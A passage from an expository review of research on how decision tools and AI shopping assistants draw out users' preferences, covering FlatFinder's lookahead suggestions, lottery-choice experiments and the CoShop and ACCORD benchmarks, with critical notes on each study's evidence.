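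InDecision is a tool that helps people work out what matters in a decision by showing them options. The user describes the decision, a language model generates eight options, and the user keeps three. The model then suggests up to six criteria that might explain those picks. The user ranks, removes or redefines them, and the cycle repeats with new options. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 11 people used the tool for decisions they were facing. Some had started with only two choices in mind and were surprised by options in between. People also thought of new criteria while looking at the options, but had forgotten most of them by the time the tool asked. An assistant should therefore ask for reactions while the options are still on the screen. The pilot didn't measure whether people ended up with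 better criteria.

People can also feel less ownership of a goal when a model writes it for them. In an experiment with 470 people, Göldi, Ungar and Guntuku (2026) compared goals that people wrote themselves with goals that a language model wrote from their personal reflections. The model's goals scored 2.3 standard deviations higher on a standard checklist for well-formed goals (specific, measurable and so on), but people's sense of ownership was 1.4 standard deviations lower. Suggesting objectives for the user to accept or reject might avoid some of this loss, since the user still decides which ones to keep.

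### Written instructions and past choices

People can also convey what they want by choosing. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an AI agent predicted people's new choices slightly better from their past choices than from their written instructions. With no information about the person, it predicted 65% of choices correctly. Past choices raised this by nine percentage points, and instructions raised it by six. People had a reason to write good instructions, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that the agent picked for them.

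Ellis and Huang compared the agent that was given the choices with a standard economic model, which gives each person a single number for how much they dislike risk and allows for random errors. Fitted to the same 13 choices, the model predicted 75% of the new ones, which is not significantly different from the agent's 74%. The agent's remaining errors therefore probably come less from the AI than from how inconsistent people are and how little 13 choices can reveal.

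Two choices were enough to match the written instructions only when they were difficult. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, raised accuracy only from 65% to 68%. Nearly everyone answers such questions the same way. Similarly, choosing a $520 flight over an otherwise identical $600 one reveals almost nothing about a traveler. A tool that learns from choices therefore needs to pick the options it shows well.

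People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while the more effective ones that Claude wrote from their choices averaged 1,546. People used the words "highest" and "chance" much more often than Claude did, while Claude favored "expected" and "value". Someone who writes that they want the highest chance of winning hasn't said how much money they would give up for a better chance, which they have to decide when they choose between two lotteries.

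Choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people who departed from standard economic theory. For example, a person might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair has the same prizes with both odds divided by four, so under the theory the preference shouldn't change. Among people who showed no reversals of this kind, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered the accuracy of the agent with instructions by 4.1 points and that of the agent with choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences may have more parts and so be harder to describe. If so, instructions might do even worse for decisions with more dimensions than a lottery has, but the experiment didn't test this.

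Past choices also include mistakes. The experiment scored both agents on how well they predicted later choices, so an agent got credit for repeating a person's errors. Someone who misjudges complicated odds will probably do so again, and an agent may learn the habit from their choices. Their instructions might be a better guide to what they were trying to do. Similarly, someone who orders takeout most nights may sincerely tell an assistant they want to cook more, though their order history would suggest otherwise.

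People seem to have failed to pick the better agent because they misjudged how accurate the agents were. Ellis and Huang asked them to guess how many choices each agent would predict correctly, and 82% had picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the agent given their instructions thought it was more accurate, when on average it was less accurate. Those who picked the agent given their choices were right about which was better but greatly overestimated the difference. An assistant that lets users decide how to convey their preferences can't count on them to pick the better way.

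An assistant could use both, but it would then have to decide which to rely on when they conflict. Ellis and Huang gave models both kinds of information. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. The same user could therefore get different results depending on the model, without knowing there had been a conflict.

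### Putting inferences into words

A choice doesn't show the reason for it. A traveler who picks the $560 flight may want the longer connection, or may prefer the airline or departure time. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses this with a method that tells people what a system has inferred from their choices and lets them correct it.

In one method, a language model looks at many pairs of options and gives reasons for choosing each one. It condenses these reasons into a short list of named dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity for movies, and compares the options on each. The system then uses a person's choices to estimate how much they care about each dimension, and ignores all other differences between the options.

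After each choice, the system shows what it would infer about the three dimensions on which the two options differ most. For example, it might infer that the person loves emotional films. In one version, people keep or delete each inference. In another, they can change it on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well the system predicted choices it hadn't learned from. Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten arbitrary ones raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the movies, even without corrections. Corrections to the inferences added the following:

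| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change on a five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few of the user's choices. They therefore suit an assistant that has a new user and can't ask for 20 choices before booking a flight.

People preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes in every version, including the movie version, where corrections didn't improve the predictions. The comparison isn't exact, because people saw summaries produced with the experiment's original settings, while the researchers calculated accuracy with settings they tuned afterward. Still, a user's approval of such a summary is weak evidence that the assistant has understood them.

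Users can also correct only the dimensions that the language model has already named. A viewer who avoids subtitled films can't tell the system so unless subtitles are one of the ten dimensions.

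## A flat-hunting tool that shows options to draw out hidden preferences

People recognize what matters to them more easily than they recall it, so a search tool may learn more by showing a well-chosen flat than by asking users to list more preferences. Viappiani and colleagues developed a way to choose such flats and tested it in FlatFinder, a website where students in Switzerland could search about 200 real housing offers. FlatFinder showed some flats because they fit the student's stated preferences and others because they might reveal unstated ones.

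### Turning reactions into a list of preferences

FlatFinder uses a method called *example-critiquing*. The user states a few preferences, the tool shows some flats, and the user reacts to them, for instance by saying that one is too far from the university. The tool adds each reaction to a list of preferences and ranks all the flats again. A preference on the list might be "rent below 600 francs, importance 4 out of 5", and a flat's score is the total importance of the preferences it satisfies. The user can change or delete any preference, and stops when they find a flat they like.

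Viappiani and colleagues illustrate the method with seven flats.

| Flat | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| B | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| C | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| D | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
| E | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| F | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| G | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

A student asks for the lowest rent. She would also like an unfurnished flat less than ten minutes from the university, but hasn't said so. No flat is best on all three counts, and flat D is the compromise she would like most.

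Some example-critiquing tools don't keep a list of the user's preferences. They look for something similar to the current flat that fixes the latest complaint. Such a tool would start with A, move to C when the student objects to the furniture, move to G when she objects to the distance, and return to C when she objects to the rent, without ever showing her D. A tool that keeps a list would also show C after her first objection, but it would move to D once she objected to the distance.

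Asking questions in a fixed order can cause a different problem. Suppose the tool begins by asking whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't care, but she knows that apartments are usually unfurnished, so she picks "apartment". The tool now favors C or even G over D because of a preference she doesn't have.

A thorough interview could avoid such mistakes, but it would be long. Decision analysts ask people to compare, say, a 30-square-meter flat an hour from the center with a 20-square-meter flat five minutes away, and repeat this for every pair of attributes that matters. Viappiani and Faltings write in *Implementing Example-based Tools for Preference-based Search* that this would take hundreds of questions even to choose a camera, and that few people on the web will put up with more than five to ten rounds of interaction.

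### Choosing suggestions by looking ahead

If a tool shows only the closest matches, they may all be alike in some way the user hasn't thought about. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop may see only models that weigh about three kilograms and never learn that lighter ones exist. FlatFinder therefore shows *suggestions* next to its best matches.

Viappiani and colleagues assume that users save effort, and state a further preference only if they expect it to lead to something better. Users will expect this only if the options on the screen differ on the feature the preference concerns, and at least one that does well on it is a realistic choice. That option must also not be at the top of the ranking already, or the user would gain nothing by stating the preference. From this they derive the *lookahead principle*: a good suggestion is likely to become the best option if the user adds one more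 preference, but is not the best under the preferences stated so far.

To apply the principle, the tool needs a definition of "best" that doesn't depend on how much weight the user gives each preference. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option dominates it. When the student has mentioned only rent, flat A dominates all the others because it is the cheapest.

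A new preference can free a flat from this position. The flat must be strictly better on the new preference than every flat that dominates it, and no worse than any flat it ties with. D, for example, has to beat A and B, which are cheaper, and must not lose to C, which costs the same. The tool estimates how likely this is for each attribute the student hasn't mentioned:

- *Furniture.* A and B are furnished and D isn't. A student who cares about furniture might want either, so the chance that the preference favors D is 0.5.
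- *Type.* A and B are rooms and D is a studio, which again gives 0.5.
- *Distance.* D is 5 minutes away, and the nearer of A and B is 17 minutes away. Distances in the catalog cover a range of 30 minutes. If the student's limit is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, it falls between 5 and 17 with a chance of 12/30, or 0.4. The tool halves this to 0.2, because it allows that a student might want to live farther away instead.

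The tool also assumes a chance of 0.5 that the student has any preference about a given attribute. The three attributes therefore have chances of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1 of making D Pareto-optimal, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.49.

In general, an option's score is 1 − ∏(1 − Pᵢδᵢ), where Pᵢ is the chance that the user has an unstated preference about attribute i, and δᵢ is the chance that such a preference lifts the option above every option that dominates it. C scores 0.45, B 0.13 and F 0.03, while E and G score 0. The tool would suggest D, the flat the student would like most. The inputs of 0.5 are guesses, so the scores are useful for ranking the flats but are not real probabilities.

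Two simpler methods do worse here. One suggests options with extreme values, such as F, the flat closest to the university. F costs 300 francs more than A, so the student might conclude that living nearby is too expensive, although D is only three minutes farther away and costs 100 francs less. The other method selects for variety and would suggest E, which differs from A in every respect. But the student could get each of those differences for less money, since C is a cheaper unfurnished apartment and B is a cheaper flat 32 minutes away. Variety is useful on dimensions the user hasn't mentioned, but it only produces worse flats when applied to the ones they have.

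Pu, Viappiani and Faltings give a similar example with flights in *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*. A traveler asks for the lowest price but would also prefer to leave from the small airport close to home. The two cheapest flights, at 200 and 250, both leave from an international airport several hours away. The option most different from those two leaves from the small airport, but it costs 900 and arrives at 6 p.m., so the traveler will probably dismiss it. A flight from the small airport that costs 400 and arrives at noon is much more likely to make the traveler mention the airport.

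Good suggestions can be low in the ranking. When Viappiani and Faltings ran repeated searches on 187 student flats, only half of the suggestions came from the top 16%, or about the first 30 flats. An assistant that picks its three options from the top ten would miss at least half of those suggestions.

### Tests with simulated users

Before involving people, Viappiani and colleagues used simulated users with randomly generated preferences to compare methods of choosing suggestions. Each user stated one preference at the start and saw five suggestions per round. In one set of tests, the options had nine attributes and the user had a preference about each. The table gives the average share of preferences that the tool discovered.

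| How the tool chose suggestions | 50 options in the catalog | 200 options |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 5% |
| Extreme values | 50% | 22% |
| Variety among the 20 best matches | 56% | 54% |
| Fewest options dominating it | 89% | 86% |
| Highest chance of becoming Pareto-optimal | 93% | 93% |

These results favor the lookahead methods partly because the simulated user behaved as the lookahead principle assumes, revealing a preference whenever doing so would make one of the suggestions optimal. The simulations therefore show that the calculation finds the right options if people behave this way, but they don't test whether people do.

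The catalogs were also random, so their attributes were unrelated, whereas in real housing larger flats tend to cost more and central ones tend to be smaller. On a catalog of 160 real student flats, choosing for variety did about as well as counting the options that dominate each flat. The full probability calculation did markedly better than both.

### Tests with students looking for housing

FlatFinder was open to the public in the winter of 2004–2005 and gave successive visitors different versions. One version showed the six best matches, and the other showed the three best matches and three suggestions. Users in both groups started with slightly more than two preferences on average and went through about three rounds. Among the 63 active users, those who saw no suggestions added an average of 0.64 preferences, while those who saw suggestions added 1.46. It's impossible to tell from the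 logs whether the extra preferences led anyone to a better flat.

Viappiani and colleagues observed 40 students as they searched with both versions of the tool, one with suggestions and one without. One group started with suggestions and the other started without them. Afterward, every student went through all 100 flats in the database and named their favorite. The researchers counted a search as accurate if the student had chosen that flat.

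| | Suggestions shown | Students who found their favorite | Preferences stated | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first search | no | 45% | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Group 1, second search | yes | 80% | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Group 2, first search | yes | 72% | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Group 2, second search | no | 67% | 4.5 | 6.3 |

The improvement of up to 78% reported in the paper's abstract is group 1's rise from 45% to 80%, relative to the starting 45%. But the 80% comes from those students' second search, when they had already learned something about the flats. It is fairer to compare the two groups' first searches, in which 72% found their favorite with suggestions and 45% without. In a group of 20, that is a difference of five or six students, so the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller. Group 2 did no better on its second search, which suggests that practice alone doesn't explain group 1's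 gain.

The suggestions didn't add to the students' effort. Students needed fewer rounds with them, and the first search took an average of 7 minutes 39 seconds, compared with 8 minutes 9 seconds without them. When asked which version was more productive, 22 of the 40 chose the one with suggestions and 13 chose the one with more matches.

It is less clear why the suggestions helped. Viappiani and colleagues expected them to work by getting people to state more preferences, and some evidence supports this. Among students who missed their favorite on the first search, 83% of those who stated more preferences the second time then found it, compared with 45% of the others. Yet in the first searches, both groups stated almost the same number of preferences (5.3 and 5.4) and still differed widely in accuracy. A statistical test of whether the additional preferences explained the gain was also inconclusive.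 The researchers think suggestions led students to state better preferences as well as more. Some students may also have seen a flat they liked among the suggestions.

*The Lookahead Principle for Preference Elicitation*, by the same three researchers, examines what was on screen when people added or changed a preference. In 100 logs, 79% of these reactions came when at least one flat shown already satisfied the preference, fully or in part. This is compatible with Pu and Chen's observation that people discover preferences by seeing them violated, because a screen with six flats can both satisfy and violate a preference. If one flat has a private kitchen, it is easier to notice that the other five don't.

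The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a quarter of all flats satisfy some preference, six flats picked at random will include at least one of them 82% of the time. The percentage was also about the same with and without suggestions. It is more telling that people who saw suggestions averaged 3.45 critiques about attributes they hadn't mentioned before, compared with 2.65 for people who didn't.

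Most search sites at the time used forms instead of examples. Viappiani and Faltings cite a survey in which only 18% of people who searched for flights on such sites were satisfied with their final choice. Another user study compared form-filling with two versions of an example-critiquing tool. Example-critiquing was almost three times as accurate and took only slightly more effort. This result reflects the whole change from forms to examples, so it can't show how much suggestions contributed.

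The suggestions may also have influenced how much the students were willing to pay. In group 1, the average rent of the chosen flat rose from 587 francs to 613 when suggestions appeared. Viappiani and colleagues interpret higher rents as a sign of satisfaction, since people pay more only if they like the flat better in other ways. That may be right, but the method also steers users toward higher rents. If a user has asked only for low rent, every suggestion must cost more than the best match, and the tool shows it because it offers something attractive for the extra money. The students named their "true favorite" after seeing these flats, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the tool uncovered a preference or helped to create it.

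Viappiani and colleagues recommend the approach for people who don't know the market well and are committing a small or moderate amount of money. They expect detailed questioning to work better for very important decisions by people who understand their own preferences.

### The best options to recommend and the best question to ask

FlatFinder used three of its six places for good matches and three for suggestions. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under certain assumptions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the user to choose from, so a tool doesn't have to give up good matches to learn about the user.

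Suppose a tool shows a user two flats. The pair's value as a recommendation is how much the user will like the better one, averaged over the kinds of user the tool might be dealing with. The pair's value as a question is how much the user will like the single flat the tool recommends next, chosen from the whole catalog after the tool learns which of the two they prefer.

In this example, 60% of renters (type 1) mainly want a low rent, and the other 40% (type 2) would happily pay for a balcony. The numbers below show how much each type values each of three flats.

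| | Cheap flat | Near copy of the cheap flat | Balcony flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (60%) | 10 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Type 2 (40%) | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

A tool that shows the two flats with the highest averages will show the cheap flat and its copy. Type 1 then gets a flat worth 10 and type 2 gets one worth 4, for an average of 7.6, which is no better than showing the cheap flat alone. The best pair is the cheap flat and the balcony flat, even though the balcony flat has the lowest average of the three. With that pair, type 1 still gets a flat worth 10, but type 2 gets one worth 9, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6.

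The varied pair also reveals more about the user. Anyone who picks the balcony flat is type 2 and anyone who picks the cheap flat is type 1, so the tool's next recommendation will be worth 9.6 on average. If the tool instead shows the cheap flat and its copy, type 1 picks the cheap flat and type 2 has no reason to prefer either. If type 2 also picks the cheap flat, the tool learns nothing and its next recommendation is worth 7.6. If type 2 chooses by coin toss, those who pick the copy reveal their type, but the value still rises only to 8.6. Near copies make the user's answer less informative in the same way when a language model writes the options.

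The proof of the general result has two steps. First, a set of options is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a recommendation, because the tool can always recommend whichever option the user picks. Second, no question is worth more than the best set to recommend. The tool would follow each answer to the best possible question with a recommendation, and showing all those recommendations together is worth at least as much as asking the question, because the user can pick the one meant for them or something better. By the first step, the best set to recommend is worth at least as much when used as a question, so it is also a best possible question.

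A good question is not always an equally good recommendation, as a third pair shows. The copy and the balcony flat also reveal the user's type, so the pair is worth 9.6 as a question, but only 9.3 as a recommendation because a type 1 renter would have to settle for the copy. A tool that chose options only for what it could learn might pick this pair. Since a user can leave at any time, it is better to show options worth taking immediately.

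Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, set out the assumptions behind the result:

- The user has a stable utility function over a finite set of attributes. The tool knows its general form, such as a weighted sum, but not the user's weights.
- The tool has a probability for each possible set of weights. A second version of the result needs only limits on the weights, and protects against the worst case instead of maximizing the average.
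- The user answers by picking a favorite from the set. The researchers also allow for mistaken answers, and find that the result is robust to the kinds of error they model.
- The tool looks only one answer ahead. A different set might be better as the start of a long series of questions.

The result compares sets of options only with one another, not with a clarifying question. In the example, "Would you pay more for a balcony?" would separate the two types just as well and take less time to read. To ask it, the tool would have to know that the two types differ over balconies, which it also has to know to pick the varied pair.

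The probabilities may also be hard to obtain. In 2006, Viappiani and colleagues doubted that a tool could rely on an assumed distribution of preferences when its users might be very diverse, and FlatFinder treated all the possibilities as equally likely. In the example, someone has to know that type 2 exists. If the tool were set up as though all renters were type 1, it would value the balcony flat at 6, and there would be no reason to show it.

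### Preferences the catalog can't reveal

FlatFinder described each flat by ten attributes, including rent, type, number of rooms, furniture, bathroom, kitchen, transport, and the distances to the university and the town center. Its lookahead calculation added up the chances of a hidden preference across only these attributes, so it could not have discovered that a user wanted a balcony. It would treat two flats with the same entries as identical even if one faced a courtyard and the other a busy road, so it would never suggest the quiet one for being quiet.

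FlatFinder can therefore draw out preferences only about features that its designers recorded. The same method could bring up connecting airports for a traveler only if the flight data listed them.

The accuracy figures don't reflect this limit, because students named their true favorite after reading through the database, not after visiting the flats. A student who can't sleep with traffic outside could have counted as a success for finding their favorite flat in the database, even if it turned out to be on a noisy street.

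The designers also have to anticipate how attributes combine. The calculation treats each preference as independent, but a student might accept a long distance to the university if there is a direct bus. The tool can take this into account only if someone has already added an attribute for it, such as total travel time.

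## Shopping assistants and users who do not know which features matter

The students who used FlatFinder understood every entry in a listing, so even a student who hadn't thought about a private kitchen could form an opinion of one on seeing it. Other products have features that mean nothing to a first-time buyer. Saracay and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an assistant for hiking boots and specifies a size, a price and a color. Boots also run narrow or wide, and the depth of the lugs (the raised treads on the sole) affects which terrain is safe to hike on. A buyer who has never heard of lugs needs to learn what they do before saying how deep they should be, and until then probably won't react to "5 mm lugs" in a product description either.

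Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus ask shoppers about their needs, search for products and write a report with recommendations. Saracay and colleagues argue that most such systems, and most tests of them, assume an "expert user" who can state every preference when asked. They propose a different user model, CoPref, and a benchmark based on it, CoShop.

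### Three kinds of feature

In CoPref, each simulated shopper has one target item, whose features define what the shopper would want. If the target costs $48, for example, the shopper would want to pay no more than $50. But at each turn t, the shopper has a view on only some of the features, a set written Sₜ. This set starts small, and a feature joins it when the assistant brings the feature up in a way that suits that type of feature.

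| Kind of feature | Example | What lets the shopper form a view |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Clothing size | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | Whether a dress is stretchy | An example item whose description mentions the feature |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation of the feature |

If the assistant asks about an experience feature, the shopper can only reply that they don't know yet or are open to anything. If it asks about a credence feature, the shopper may ask for an explanation instead of answering. Asking as many questions as possible therefore works well with an expert user but poorly with a CoPref user.

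The three names come from economics, where an experience feature is one that buyers can judge only by using the product. CoPref uses a looser definition, under which reading about an example is enough. But a hiker can't tell from a description whether a boot will start to pinch after ten miles.

Saracay and colleagues checked the model against real people by asking 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. Each person answered questions about ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for examples on some features and explanations on others. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Gender was the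 only feature that drew the same kind of response from everyone, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

The study shows that people often lack a ready answer and usually reach one with help. CoPref's central rule is that the help has to match the feature, but the study doesn't show this, because everyone received the kind of help they had asked for. Some who asked for examples might have done equally well with an explanation. The researchers also counted "I don't care" as a settled preference, although someone might choose it because they don't know what difference the feature makes. The participants were mostly young, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth.

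### How CoShop tests an assistant

CoShop covers clothing, movies and books, with 100 simulated shoppers for each. Every shopper is based on a real customer's records, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. A clothing shopper starts with a view on about 4 of the target's 37 features, and a movie viewer with a view on about 2 of 88. Each test has four stages:

1. *Conversation.* The assistant has up to five turns, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items from the catalog.
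2. *Research.* It searches the catalog more thoroughly, retrieving up to 250 items.
3. *Report.* It describes five recommendations.
4. *Selection.* The shopper picks one of the five, using only the report and the features they now have a view on.

The assistant succeeds only if the shopper picks the target. Many earlier benchmarks gave credit for including the target in the list, but a list doesn't much help someone who can't tell which item suits them. If the report contains the ideal boots and four similar pairs, a hiker who doesn't know that width matters may choose the wrong pair.

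The researchers tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also ran two easier versions of the test. In one, the assistant received all of the shopper's preferences at the start. In the other, it still had to find them out, but every feature was a search feature, so it could learn any preference by asking. The table shows, for the two larger commercial models, how often the shopper ended up with the target.

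| Model | What the shopper could tell the assistant | Clothing | Movies | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Everything, at the start | 98% | 92% | 93% |
| | Anything, when asked | 70% | 51% | 33% |
| | Only what they had formed a view on (CoPref) | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | Everything, at the start | 97% | 31% | 60% |
| | Anything, when asked | 84% | 31% | 56% |
| | Only what they had formed a view on (CoPref) | 56% | 21% | 6% |

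Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% across the three domains with full preferences, but 27.6% with CoPref shoppers. GPT-5.2's 56% for clothing was the best result any model achieved with CoPref shoppers in any domain.

Saracay and colleagues conclude that the models are good at finding items and fail because shoppers learn so little from the conversation. The results only partly support this. Sonnet 4.6 lost 67 points on average, but it lost 43 of them even in the version where shoppers could answer any question. Five turns and 20 questions are too few to ask about 88 features one at a time, so much of its difficulty was ordinary preference elicitation. GPT-5.2's results for books fit the paper's explanation better, since its success rate fell from 56% to 6% once questions were no longer enough. For movies, though, it found the target only 31% of the time even when it was given every preference.

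CoShop's search task is also easier than real shopping in one respect, because the assistant searches a single catalog that describes every item in the same terms. *ShoppingComp* (2025) tests whether models can find real products that meet complex needs on the open web, where irrelevant results get in the way.

The distinction between listing the target and getting the shopper to pick it mattered most for clothing. GPT-5.2's five recommendations included the target 65% of the time, nine points more often than the shopper picked it. The researchers then repeated the selection stage, giving complete descriptions of the five items to shoppers who had a view on every feature. These shoppers chose the target more often than the models had ranked it first. A well-informed user can therefore correct an assistant's ranking if the right item is on the list.

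### What the models did with their turns

Each model's instructions described the three kinds of feature and how to handle each. Even so, the typical conversation contained six to ten questions, four to eight example items, and no explanations.

Many of the questions couldn't have taught the shopper anything. When one shopper wanted a plain black T-shirt, GPT-5.2 suggested a floral design, then asked eight questions in a row about whether the shopper still wanted the crew neck, the short sleeves, the price limit and other things they had already specified. A fifth of its questions were of this sort. It also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, apparently to save the shopper's time, and began searching without knowing most of their preferences.

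The examples often revealed little, because the models described items mainly by the features the shopper had already mentioned. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the shopper asked for more detail about an item and got the same features back. Claude Haiku 4.5 described items that weren't in the catalog in 47% of its conversations. By the end, no model had uncovered more than 54% of the shoppers' preferences in any domain.

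CoShop may understate how often the models explained features. It counts an explanation only if it is at least a paragraph long, but the models were instructed to keep their messages brief. The paper also reports that no model brought out any credence features, but two of its transcripts show otherwise. In these, a simulated shopper looking for a dress asked GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 to explain the fabrics they had mentioned. Both did, and the shopper then chose cotton. The models could explain a feature when asked but seldom did so unprompted, and a real shopper may be too embarrassed or hurried to ask.

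### Fuller descriptions of the same items

Saracay and colleagues tested whether better descriptions would help. For two of the models, they replaced the model's descriptions of items during the conversation with ones that mentioned every feature in the catalog, and changed nothing else.

| Model | Preferences brought out | Shoppers who picked the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44% → 61% | 36% → 46% |
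| gpt-oss-120b | 29% → 39% | 19% → 30% |

The first gain comes partly from how the test is designed. By definition, these shoppers form a view on an experience feature when a description mentions it, and such features make up more than half of a clothing shopper's preferences and about 80% of a movie viewer's. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, because the assistant still had to use what it learned to find the item.

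A person wouldn't read descriptions this long. The clothing catalog has 77 features, and the simulated shopper processes a long description as easily as a short one. An assistant for real people would have to mention a few well-chosen features the shopper hadn't brought up. FlatFinder's lookahead calculation is one way to choose them, but CoShop doesn't test this or any other method.

The researchers also gave the same two models access to the shopper's past purchases or ratings, which might have reduced the need for conversation. This didn't help, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy for clothing fell from 42% to 34%. With 100 shoppers per domain, a drop of that size could be due to chance.

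### How realistic the simulated shoppers are

CoShop assigns features to the three kinds using purchase records, because nobody could ask the original customers. For each feature of the target, it compares how common the target's value is in the catalog with how common it is among the customer's past purchases:

s = log₂(share of the catalog ÷ share of the customer's purchases)

If s is below −1, the customer has bought that value more than twice as often as its share of the catalog would predict, and the feature counts as a search feature. If s is 1 or more, or the customer has never bought that value, it counts as a credence feature. Anything in between is an experience feature. Suppose 10% of the garments in the catalog are green and the target is green. A customer whose past purchases were more than 20% green would know that they wanted green. A customer at 12% would have to see an example,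 and one at 4% would need an explanation of color.

This rule measures how unusual a customer's habits are, not what they understand. Saracay and colleagues give price as a typical search feature, but under the rule it was a search feature for only 14% of clothing shoppers, an experience feature for 60% and a credence feature for 26%. One shopper talking to GPT-5.2 said it had no budget in mind, then mentioned a $40 limit after seeing six dresses that cost between $10 and $22. For books, the author's name was a credence feature for all 100 readers, so none could say which author they wanted until the assistant had explained authors to them.

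The benchmark also relies on a language model to identify which features an assistant's message refers to. On a sample of 50 questions, the model's labels matched those of human reviewers 74% of the time. When it labeled a question as unrelated to any of the shopper's features, the reviewers agreed only 59% of the time. As a result, the shopper mistakenly answered "I don't know yet" to some sensible questions, including one from GPT-5.2 about necklines that the dress shopper should have been able to answer.

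The researchers tried removing this step by having assistants name the catalog features they were referring to. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 36% to 6%, mostly because it got the names wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that misread messages are not the main cause of failure. But the assistants now had to get the feature names right, so the test can't show how well the models would do if CoShop read their messages correctly.

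Another weakness is that only one item counts as correct. A real shopper might be just as happy with a similar dress, or might regret the one they bought. CoShop's second score, out of 100, gives credit for items similar to the target. For clothing, the items that GPT-5.2's shoppers picked averaged 92, compared with 68 for a program that chose at random among items matching the opening request. Many of GPT-5.2's failures on clothing were therefore probably near misses. For books, GPT-5.2 averaged 77 and the random program 76, so near misses don't explain its failures there.

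CoPref's preferences also never change, and a single example or explanation is always enough to bring one out. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that both simplifications make the shoppers easier to help. As in other tests with simulated users, the target fixes each preference in advance. A hiker who sees three wide boots and one narrow one might come to want something different from a hiker who sees the reverse, but CoPref cannot represent this, and an assistant that steered its users would be penalized only if it missed the target.

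The simulated dress shopper shows how odd fixed preferences can look. It first asked for a simple dress, "nothing too fussy". Its target dress had a frilled collar and a gathered waist, and it started asking for both as the assistant described dresses to it. A real person might change their mind like this, but the program's preferences had included the frills from the start. The language model that wrote its messages had added the remark about fussiness.

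### Preferences that only the right product brings up

*ACCORD* also includes preferences that a general question can't bring out, but its rule for revealing them is stricter. In its shopping tasks, the simulated shopper reveals a triggered preference only when the assistant mentions the exact value the shopper would like. In CoShop, the assistant can mention any value of the feature. For example, when one of the dresses GPT-5.2 showed was stretchy, the shopper replied that it had just realized it wanted one that wasn't. An *ACCORD* shopper with the same preference would not have revealed it until the assistant mentioned a dress without stretch. CoShop's rule is closer to Pu and Chen's observation that people discover a preference when they see something violate it.

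Some of the triggered preferences are also rather arbitrary. The designers created them by looking for unusual options of the target product that a shopper would be unlikely to think of. In one task, a person on a plant-based diet wants a protein powder, and the triggered preference is for a pack of 19 servings. A real customer would probably accept a pack of 20. The preferences in the travel tasks are more natural, such as wanting a meal on a flight after learning that one airline serves meals.

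The low scores for triggered preferences are partly due to the simulated users. The designers checked the replies and found that when an assistant mentioned the right value, the simulated users revealed the preference only 78% of the time in shopping and 75% in travel. The 100 shopping tasks also included only about 35 triggered preferences, so small differences between the models' scores mean little. Neither problem is large enough to explain scores of 0.09 to 0.30.

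A more likely cause is how little the models told the shopper. In the shopping tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 typically made a purchase without sending the user a single message, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models, typically sent two. The designers tried making the models state before each step whether they were unsure about anything the user wanted, and ask if so. This didn't reliably help. The weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns, and the share of travel tasks that Llama 3.1 70B completed fell from 96% to 23%. An instruction to resolve uncertainty can't help much if the assistant is unaware that pack sizes or airline meals might matter to the user.

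### Users who can answer and users who change their minds

Assistants can do badly even when users know exactly what they want. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users up to three fixed preferences and had them answer every question truthfully. The assistant could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each question, it wrote a full answer to the user's request, and a judge (another language model) checked whether the answer satisfied all the preferences.

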